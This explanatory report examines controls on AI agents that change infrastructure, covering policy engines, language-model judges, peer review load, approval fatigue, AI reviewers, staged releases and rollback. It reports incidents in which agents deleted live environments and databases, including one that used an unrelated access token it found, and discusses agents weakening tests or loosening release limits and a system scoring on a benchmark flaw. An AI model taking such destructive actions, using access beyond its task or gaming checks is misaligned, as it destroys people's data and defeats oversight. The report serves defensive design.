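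Formal analysis can check a policy against every possible request, whereas tests cover only chosen cases. For example, a solver could find a request that deletes a production database and still passes, or prove that none exists. In a conceptual design from Oracle, a model drafts a rule, software checks its form, and an offline analysis looks for conflicts, missing cases and rules that can never apply. People then approve the rule before the engine uses it. No analysis can establish that the rules match what the organisation wants, or that the facts supplied to the engine are true.

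Policies from different teams may conflict. If one Cedar policy permits an action and another forbids it, Cedar forbids it. Millstone and colleagues apply the strictest applicable verdict, so the order of the rules makes no difference. Progent lets an organisation rank its general policies, and a policy drafted for one task can't permit what they forbid. Applying the strictest rule is safe but can make legitimate work impossible. If a security rule requires the reporting database to stay in one data centre, and a cost rule forbids machines above 32 GB there, nobody can carry out plan A. An analysis before release could reveal this conflict, but people have to decide which rule to relax.

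Even consistent rules sometimes block reasonable requests. The policy above forbids deleting a production database even if nobody has used it for years. The team could add an exception for databases that their owners have marked as retired, but each exception could also allow a wrongful deletion.

Designs also differ in what information the agent receives after a refusal. Progent returns the reason so that the agent can try something else, and the VeriGuard results suggest that this helps agents finish their work. The proxy built by Millstone and colleagues reveals only that the call failed, because an explanation could disclose the policy or the existence of protected data. In the slow database example, the reason "production databases may not be deleted" reveals nothing secret and could steer the agent towards plan A.

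### Requirements that need a judge

Some requirements don't fit into a rule about actions and targets. For example, an airline may want its agent to cancel a reservation only if the customer requested it, and not if they just asked about the terms. The cancellation call is identical in both cases. The main argument for including a language model in the check is that it can read the conversation and judge whether the customer requested the cancellation.

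*Think Before You Act* combines both kinds of check in a system called JevAct. A model first compiles a written policy into code and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks facts such as dates and amounts, and a separate judge model, Kev-27B, estimates the probability that the answer to each question is "yes". A question fails only if that probability is 5% or less. If the check finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its proposal.

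In simulated telephone support, JevAct increased the share of tasks solved in all three attempts for all eight agent models tested, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Even with the same checks, success ranged from 17.5% for GPT-4.1 to 82.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer. On airline tasks, four of six models improved and two got worse.

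Most of the airline benefit seems to have come from the code. In a single trial with GPT-4.1, the agent solved 50% of tasks without checks, 57.1% with the judge's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Returning every proposed change once left the figure at 50%. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, returning every change once helped as much as the full system, so the judge's verdicts may have added nothing there.

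A judge can also block legitimate work. JevAct checks whether agents are giving up when they transfer a customer to a person. This check flagged 26% of transfers in airline cases that were otherwise solved, so the researchers switched it off for the airline tasks. In VeriGuard's tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the drafted program and a language model that judged compliance directly both stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks under the language model, compared with 63.3% under the program.

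The timing of a check also matters. Millstone and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 review the agent's messages to the user. In 58.6% of those runs, protected data had already reached the agent, a protected value appeared in the answer or a forbidden change took effect. With the proxy and the same agent, the figure was zero. This reviewer saw only text written after the tools had run, so the comparison provides little evidence about judges that act before a tool runs.

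JevAct has two weaknesses that would matter more for infrastructure. After the agent has had two chances to revise a change, its next proposal runs without a check. This prevents endless loops, but it would let a deletion through on the third attempt. Also, of 101 incorrect changes the researchers examined, 42 violated none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the company's policy rather than the customer's request.

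The reliability problem is easier to manage if a judge can only make the written rules' verdict stricter. A mistaken objection then wastes time, and a missed problem leaves the team no worse off than with the rules alone, as long as nobody loosens the rules because a judge is present. Such a judge still brings back the delays and inconsistent verdicts that Microsoft wanted to avoid, so it makes most sense for actions where those drawbacks are small compared with the possible damage. For the reporting database, a judge could hold back a resize because the team had only asked why the reports were slow, but it could not allow a deletion that the forbid rule had blocked.

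## What does peer review catch, and can it keep up?

The policy for the reporting database requires a person to review the resize in plan A. Under peer review, someone other than the author has to approve a change, and that person can object for reasons nobody has written into a rule. The reviewer may know that the reports became slow on the day a colleague added a badly written chart. In that case the agent has misunderstood the problem, and a larger machine would only hide the real cause. Or the company may intend to retire the database next month, which would make doubling its memory out of proportion.

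A reviewer can also catch an omission that no rule covers yet. For example, the plan includes no step to warn the managers that they will lose their reports for a minute while they close the monthly accounts. If the omission recurs, the team can write a rule for it so that the reviewer no longer has to catch it.

### How the gate works

With infrastructure as code, a team often applies whatever is on the main branch to the live system, so anyone who can change that branch can change the system. The team can protect the branch on GitHub or a similar service, which then blocks direct edits and merges a pull request only after its tests have passed and enough people other than its author have approved it. A file in the repository lists the owners of each folder, so a change to the database's settings needs approval from someone who runs the database.

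With agents, it is less obvious who the author is. If an agent submits a pull request from its own account, the developer who gave it the task counts as a different person and may be able to approve the change alone, without any independent review. To keep duties separate, the rule should bar both the agent and the person who directed it from approving the change. The same rule should cover changes to the list of owners and the protection settings, because an agent that could edit them could choose its own reviewer.

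Named owners matter because many people now use AI to change code they don't know well. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 67.5% of the pull requests that people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code. The projects approved these contributors' work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work.

The reviewer also needs the right evidence. For plan A, this would include:

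- the team's original request, in its own words
- the computed list of changes, with any deletion clearly marked
- the measurements from the trial on the copy
- the policy engine's verdict on each step
- the way back if the resize fails

The original request is easy to leave out of a review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can check only whether code is consistent with itself, not whether it does what someone wanted. A human reviewer who sees only the edit from 32 to 64 GB has largely the same limitation.

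An agent's explanation is of limited use to a reviewer, because a fluent argument can make a bad plan seem reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. When Anthropic added both, the checker did worse on a set of cases where agents had overstepped their instructions. The checker was a model, but human reviewers could sensibly take a similar precaution by reading the computed changes before the agent's explanation.

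### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times and Amazon have given different accounts of the cause.

According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention. Employees also said this was the second disruption in recent months to involve AI tools.

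Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the "extremely limited event" was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

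The newspaper's account suggests that the missing control was review by a second person. Kiro's reported choice closely resembles plan B, and a reviewer who saw "delete" next to a live environment would have had a good chance of stopping it. In Amazon's account, the missing control was a narrower set of permissions, which would have blocked the deletion whoever proposed it. The two accounts are compatible on this point, since Kiro may have decided on the deletion and the role's permissions may have allowed it. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete anything.

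The new safeguard, "peer review for production access," is also slightly ambiguous. It could mean that a colleague approves who gets access or approves each change. A colleague reviewing only access might have noticed the misconfigured role but would not have seen the planned deletion.

### A queue that grows

Suppose a company's agents and developers submit 40 changes a day, and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 800 minutes. If the reviewers have 600 minutes between them, they finish 30 changes and fall ten behind every day:

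backlog after n days = n × (40 − 600/20) = 10n

After a five-day week, 50 changes are queued, and a new one waits about 1.7 working days for its turn. After four weeks, the wait is almost seven working days.

Waiting also creates more work because plans go stale. At the earlier example's rate of one relevant change every four hours, only about 4% of plans would still be valid after 1.7 eight-hour days, so reviewers would have to recheck nearly all of them.

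Having just enough time on average doesn't solve the problem either, because changes arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average time from submission to decision is

T = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With 20-minute reviews, T is 100 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 400 minutes at 95%.

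### A company that doubled its output

A real company can keep the queue from growing by reviewing less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, it compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

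Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably explains only part of this increase. The main estimate of its effect, which removes company-wide trends, is a factor of 1.46, and developers chose for themselves when to start and how much to use the tools. Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
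| Total pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times baseline |
| People acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times baseline |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Careful review therefore continued but didn't grow with the volume of code. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. If that share and the total volume are measured from the same baseline, about nine times as many changes were merged without human review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

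The company's figures didn't show any damage. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although a footnote gives a fall from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when review has become more lenient. Reversals are more informative, but they miss faults that nobody has noticed and faults that someone repairs in another way. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out some harm.

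This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but other data also suggest that people are giving code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. However, weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. Human comments per line of code also fell.

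Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61% had no review. Whether a pull request gets reviewed depends largely on the project. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by people. But only 8% of the reviewed pull requests by agents had purely human review, compared with 25% of those by people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, so a count of human comments can overstate how much checking took place.

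The evidence on delay is mixed. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average. The first study compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. The second compared raw averages, which don't account for the possibility that agents get easier tasks.

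### From code to releases

If review holds back AI-written code, output should grow less at the later stages of development than at the earlier ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, was associated with 180% more commits (recorded sets of code changes), 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

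Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, including pull request review. Their economic model fits the figures if AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, but they didn't measure how much of the gap review causes. Pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level and releases to only 1.3 times, but testing, polishing and deciding what to publish also happen between those stages. Developers may also put more changes into each release. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary published by MIT Sloan, Eastwood says the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents because those agents can't release software directly.

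By contrast, most of the extra pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied did get through. When review capacity is limited, a team can slow down or approve changes that nobody has read closely, and only the slowdown shows up in output statistics.

### Approval fatigue

People also become less careful when they approve too many things in a row. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them.

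An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker, which uses a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

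The comparison favours a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers worked on an unfamiliar task in a test environment. Someone responsible for a live database would probably pay more attention. But most testers missed a clearly dangerous command even early in a session, so showing fewer prompts wouldn't by itself make this kind of approval reliable.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker let 17% through. In most of the cases it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic says the checker can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its later article still recommends human review for such changes.

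### Can another model do the reviewing?

Since AI reviewers don't tire, a company could have one model check another's work. How much this adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If A is the author's failure to notice an error and B is the reviewer's, then

P(both miss) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If an author and a reviewer each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both. But if the reviewer misses 80% of the errors that the author missed, 24% get past both, so the review adds very little.

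Two copies of one model learned from the same data and have the same gaps, so they are likely to misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Models also seem to favour their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to another author.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.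 Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so these figures don't carry over directly to code.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment using coding agents. In the original, people independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new study, various combinations of agent, model and programming language produced 48 programs that passed an initial test, and each then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

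Diversity still reduced failures. When the researchers combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The experiment compared authors rather than reviewers, but it suggests that a second model helps least when the request is unclear. For example, if the request is "Speed up the database", a second model could accept plan B for the same reason that the first one proposed it.

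In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. Song, the only author, couldn't fully verify some of the records.

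Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read the draft and rewrite it, but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
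| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts helped considerably, but GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts broke 13 working programs and fixed only three. GPT-5.5 did improve its own drafts, so review by the same model can help. Having Claude write the program alone was at least as successful as having it correct GPT-5.5's draft, and cost about half as much.

A reviewer that can only approve or reject can't break a working program in this way, but it can reject one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often fault correct code and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. False alarms take up the human time that AI review is supposed to save. Developers also seem to find AI comments less useful than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers,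 a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. Adoption rates don't measure how many defects each kind of reviewer found.

An AI reviewer is therefore worth having as an extra filter before human review, especially if it is at least as capable as the change's author and can see the original request. Its approval shouldn't count as the required approval for a risky change. At He and colleagues' company, AI review became more common while human review declined, so a team that adds AI reviewers should track human review separately.

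### Reducing the load

The team could also change what reaches the reviewers. These rough estimates are for the queue of 40 changes a day, which needs 800 minutes of review when only 600 are available. All the assumptions are invented except the 39%, which comes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code.

| Remedy | Assumption | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Each change becomes two, at 8 minutes each | 640 |
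| Plan before code | Each plan takes 5 minutes, reviewers reject 39%, and the remaining changes take 15 minutes each | 566 |
| Risk-based routing | 15 low-risk changes need no person | 500 |
| Tests in place of some reading | Each review takes 14 minutes | 560 |

Smaller changes are easier to understand and reverse, but they save time only if the parts together take less time to review than the whole. Here, the total is still over the limit. Splitting a change can also hide its overall effect. One pull request might remove a database's deletion protection, and another might delete the database a day later, with a different reviewer for each. Reviewers need to see how the parts fit together.

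Anthropic's data gives some support for reviewing the plan first. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous, but a person is there precisely to judge whether the agent understood the goal. Objecting at this stage also saves the work of writing and reviewing the code. The estimate of 566 minutes is optimistic, because many rejected plans will come back revised. A team also has to check that the code matches the approved plan. Terraform makes this easier because the executor can apply the saved plan that the reviewer read.

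Risk-based routing sends only some changes to a person. It saves the most time in this example, but it depends on a sound way of ranking actions by risk. Some projects already seem to do something similar. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at open-source projects that sometimes merge pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (restructured code that should behave as before) and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates varied much less by type of change for human authors.

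Exempting changes to tests from review is riskier than it looks, because tests are one of the other gates. An agent that can't make its code pass a test might delete or weaken the test, and the code would then go through. A team that relies on tests should have a person review any change that removes or weakens one.

Tests can take over part of the reviewer's reading because they run the same way on every change. Someone other than the agent should write them, as with the trials on a copy. Tests can also miss rare faults. Every program in the analysis by Ron and colleagues had first passed 200 random tests, yet the average program later failed on 387 of a million inputs. At that failure rate, 200 random tests have about a 7% chance of finding a fault.

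For the reporting database, a script can confirm that plan A keeps every row and makes the reports fast enough. That leaves the reviewer time to consider whether the team needs a larger machine and whether the restart can wait until the managers have finished their accounts.

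## How do staged releases limit the damage from an approved change?

A change can pass every check and still fail because the tests missed a case or the live system differs from the test copy. A staged release extends an approved change to more people in steps, with a check before each one, so a fault reaches few people before the release stops.

Suppose the reviewer rejects the larger machine because a badly written chart is slowing the reports. The agent rewrites the chart's query, and the reviewer approves the new version. The release pipeline, which is ordinary software that takes changes from approval to live use, then runs these steps:

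| Step | What happens to the new query | What evidence this adds | Who or what may advance it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Software packages the approved code | The package contains the approved version | Build software |
| Automated tests | Scripts run reports with known answers | The results are correct in the chosen cases | Test software |
| Staging copy | The query runs on a permanent copy of the live system | It works with realistic data and alongside other programs | Test software, or a person for a major change |
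| Small live share | 5% of report requests use the new query | It copes with real requests and live data | Monitoring software, after a set time and number of requests |
| Wider use | 25% of requests use it, then all of them | It copes with full load and rarer requests | Monitoring software, or a named person |
| Stop or rollback | Every request uses the old query again | The reports recover, or the fault lies elsewhere | Monitoring software, or anyone on the team |

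The pipeline should build the package once and use that same package in every later step. If it built another one for the live system, the test results would be for a different package.

In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of live work. Monitoring software compares the old and new versions over the same minutes, so that a slowdown on a busy afternoon isn't mistaken for a fault in the new version. The software stops the release if the new version exceeds limits that the team set beforehand, such as an error rate of 1%. The team should also run some reports on both versions and compare the totals, because a query that left out last week's sales would be fast and produce no errors.

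### How much does a small share save?

The expected number of failures before a rollback is

failures = requests per minute × share using the new version × failure rate × minutes

For example, a web shop might get 1,000 requests a minute and release a new version that fails on 2% of the requests it handles. Ten minutes at 5% of traffic would cause 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 10 = 10 failures, compared with 200 at full traffic. Each extra minute before the rollback finishes would add one failure at 5% and 20 at full traffic.

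A small share also yields less evidence. If the new version fails on one request in 1,000, the 500 requests it handles in those ten minutes have a 39% chance of including a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 requests, or an hour at a 5% share. The pipeline should therefore wait for a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time. With 20 reports an hour, 5% is one report, and the team would learn more by giving the new query to one willing manager and comparing every result with the old query's.

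The formula holds only if each failure affects one request. A request that locks a table or deletes shared rows can affect everyone, even if the new version handles just 5% of traffic. Isolating users from each other helps. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure networks, the separation between customers' networks limited the damage. Changing the interface the agent used affected its success and cost, but not how often it harmed neighbouring customers.

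### Who may change the stop conditions?

If the agent can edit the release pipeline, it can defeat every step in it. Suppose the error limit is 1% and the agent raises it to 5%. The version that fails on 2% of requests would then reach everyone and be recorded as having passed. An agent might do this without bad intent, just as it might weaken a test that its code can't pass.

People should therefore own the pipeline's files, the limits and the monitoring, and the agent's account should have no write access to them. The agent can read the results and ask to stop a release, but it shouldn't be able to advance one. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) applies a similar separation to recovery. Agents propose repairs built from seven permitted operations, and separate software validates each proposal before it runs.

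### Amazon's retail incidents

A dispute over Amazon's shopping site in early 2026 also centers on how far an error can spread. Fortune (2026) reported on 12 March that the site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including one that left shoppers unable to check out or see account information and prices for six hours. Citing the Financial Times, it also reported that an internal document had initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone had then deleted the reference.

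Amazon had published a rebuttal the day before, noting that the newspaper had already corrected some of its initial claims. According to Amazon, only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

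The two sides disagree partly about which step to call the cause. The bad advice came from an AI tool, but a person acted on it, and Amazon's systems let the error spread. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, reads the statement as an admission that Amazon lacked safeguards against one person acting on bad information. Quinn is a persistent critic of the company, but this reading stays close to Amazon's own words. Limiting the spread would have helped wherever the advice came from. But Amazon doesn't describe the change, so it's unclear whether a canary release would have caught it.

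The changes that followed are also disputed. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation before each deployment. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the reset applied to all engineers.

### What a rollback can't restore

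Rolling back the chart's query is easy because the query only reads data. Other actions take full effect the moment they run, and restoring the old software doesn't reverse them. Sending an email to 5% of customers first reduces the number of wrong emails, but nobody can recall the ones already sent.

| Action | Why rollback isn't enough | Substitute | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database | The old software has no data to read | Delay the deletion, and keep a backup the executor can't delete | Nobody notices before the delay ends, or the backup is out of date |
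| Pay a supplier | The money has left the account | Ask a second person to approve it, and request a refund if it was wrong | The supplier refuses or has gone bankrupt |
| Send a message | Someone may already have acted on it | Hold it until the rest of the task succeeds, then send a correction if necessary | Some people read only the first message |
| Convert stored data | The original values may be gone | Keep the old values beside the new ones until checks pass | The two sets drift apart |

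A refund or a correction is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one. It doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. A customer who receives a correction has still seen the wrong message, and cancelling a hotel room may still incur a fee.

For data migrations, teams usually postpone the destructive step instead of staging the release. Suppose a migration converts prices from text to numbers and misreads "1,250" as 1.25. If it overwrites the text, the team can restore the old program but not the old prices. If it writes the numbers to a second column, the team can compare the two columns, switch reports to the new one gradually and delete the text weeks later.

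### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. PocketOS's founder described the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and the hosting company, Railway, gave its account in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

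According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deleting live data. One request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, deleted the volume in nine seconds.

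When asked afterward to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. An explanation requested after the event is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Its instructions included a rule against destructive commands, another written rule that nothing enforced.

The backups disappeared too. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data and that PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

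Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware quotes a message from Crane confirming the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups. The explanation doesn't include which copy Railway restored.

Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Both say the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same action by 48 hours, and the company has since extended that delay to the API and to backups. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a delay would have given PocketOS ample time to cancel the deletion.

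A canary release would not have helped, because the agent never used the release pipeline. Separate staging credentials would have stopped the agent, provided it could not access a token for the live system.

### Backups that survive the deletion

PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted the data also removed them from view. Something similar happened in February 2026 to DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, describes how the site's operator moved to a new computer without Terraform's state file, which records the existing systems, so Terraform began creating duplicates. The operator told Claude Code to remove the duplicates and later pointed it to an archive from the old computer. Claude Code replaced the current state file with the archived one, which listed the live systems, and then ran a command that destroyed everything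 it listed.

Deleting the database also deleted its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found one that the customer couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The operator accepts the blame for delegating these commands and now reviews every plan and runs every command personally. The case also shows why the agent should have no write access to the state file, since the destroy command worked as intended but the agent had changed what it applied to.

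Copying data to another location doesn't necessarily protect it either. In 2024, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* reported that an Australian fund's data disappeared from Google Cloud despite copies in more than one region. A backup with another company saved the fund. Replication keeps copies identical, so it can copy a deletion too. A protected backup needs its own credentials, which neither the agent nor the executor has, and a minimum retention period that those credentials can't shorten.

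A team also has to know that it can restore the backup. DataTalks.Club now creates a new database from its backup every night and runs a simple counting query on it. Also checking the date of the newest entry would catch a backup that loads properly but is months old.

### Making plan B safer

By the earlier estimates, plan B in its original form would lose about 4,800 rows and stop the reports for 102 minutes. With the substitutes above, the plan would run in a different order:

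1. The executor takes a new snapshot, and a separate backup service copies it to an account the executor can't access.
2. The executor creates a larger database from the new snapshot while the old one keeps running.
3. It copies over entries made since the snapshot, and a script compares the rows in both databases.
4. One manager's reports move to the new database. If they are correct, the executor briefly blocks new entries, copies the last ones and moves everyone else.
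5. The old database stays for seven days in a form that nobody can edit.
6. A second person, who did not approve the original plan, approves the deletion.

The reports now stop only during the switch, and a mistake in the first five steps leaves the old data in place. The policy's forbid rule would still block the last step until the team added an exception for retired databases.

Rolling back becomes harder with time. At 400 new rows an hour, a rollback two hours after the switch would leave 800 rows only in the new database, and the team would have to copy them back as a compensating action. After a week, the old database would be useful mainly as a record. The team also pays for two databases during that week, which is one reason to prefer plan A.

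### Agents that undo their own attempts

An agent can also roll back changes as part of its normal work. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from IBM and two universities that repairs faults in cloud services without human intervention. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. If the repair makes matters worse, an undo component reverses it.

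The comparison uses a severity score:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinite severity. STRATUS records the state of the system, runs at most 20 commands and calculates the score again. It keeps the changes if the score has not risen. Otherwise, it reverses each command, starting with the most recent. In one example, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

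On 13 repair problems with GPT-4o, an older model, the undo made a large difference:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Without the undo, each new attempt started from whatever the last one had broken. The sample is small, and the first two rows differ by six problems. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, but in eight cases it benefited from a flaw in the test. Restarting the failing component removed the artificial fault because the fault-injection program no longer recognised it. The health checks then passed, but a real fault such as a wrong setting would probably have survived the restart.

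The guarantee that severity never rises covers only the state between attempts, as other agents see it. During an attempt severity can rise, and customers would notice if a repair took a service offline for a few minutes. The guarantee also depends on a perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in complex systems.

Plan B would count as a success under the severity score, which doesn't measure missing rows. STRATUS would have to stop the plan earlier, using its rule that every action must be reversible. It rejects destructive actions it can't reverse, or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

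### Holding an action until the task succeeds

Later systems try to delay effects that nobody can undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The software makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, possibly for a fee, but holds the email until the whole task succeeds. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

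In a customer-service simulation where 30% of tool calls hit an artificial fault, Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, while six other methods managed 0–7%. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails it should have blocked and sent all 500 valid ones. These results depend on someone classifying each tool correctly. If someone misclassified sending email as reversible, Atomix would send messages immediately.

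*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to an agent's files. Changes go into a temporary copy, outgoing messages wait in a queue, and software checks the combined result before releasing anything. In one test, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted far more files than the policy allowed. Cordon discarded the deletions before they reached the real folder.

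Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in tests, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built those tasks around the weaknesses that Cordon addresses, so a high score was likely. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, but this was measured on local files, not a large database. After releasing a message, Cordon can only record what happened and support a correction.

*POLAR* (2026) criticises this line of work because people can inspect the recovery path only after the actions have run. It proposes scoring how reversible each action is before it runs.

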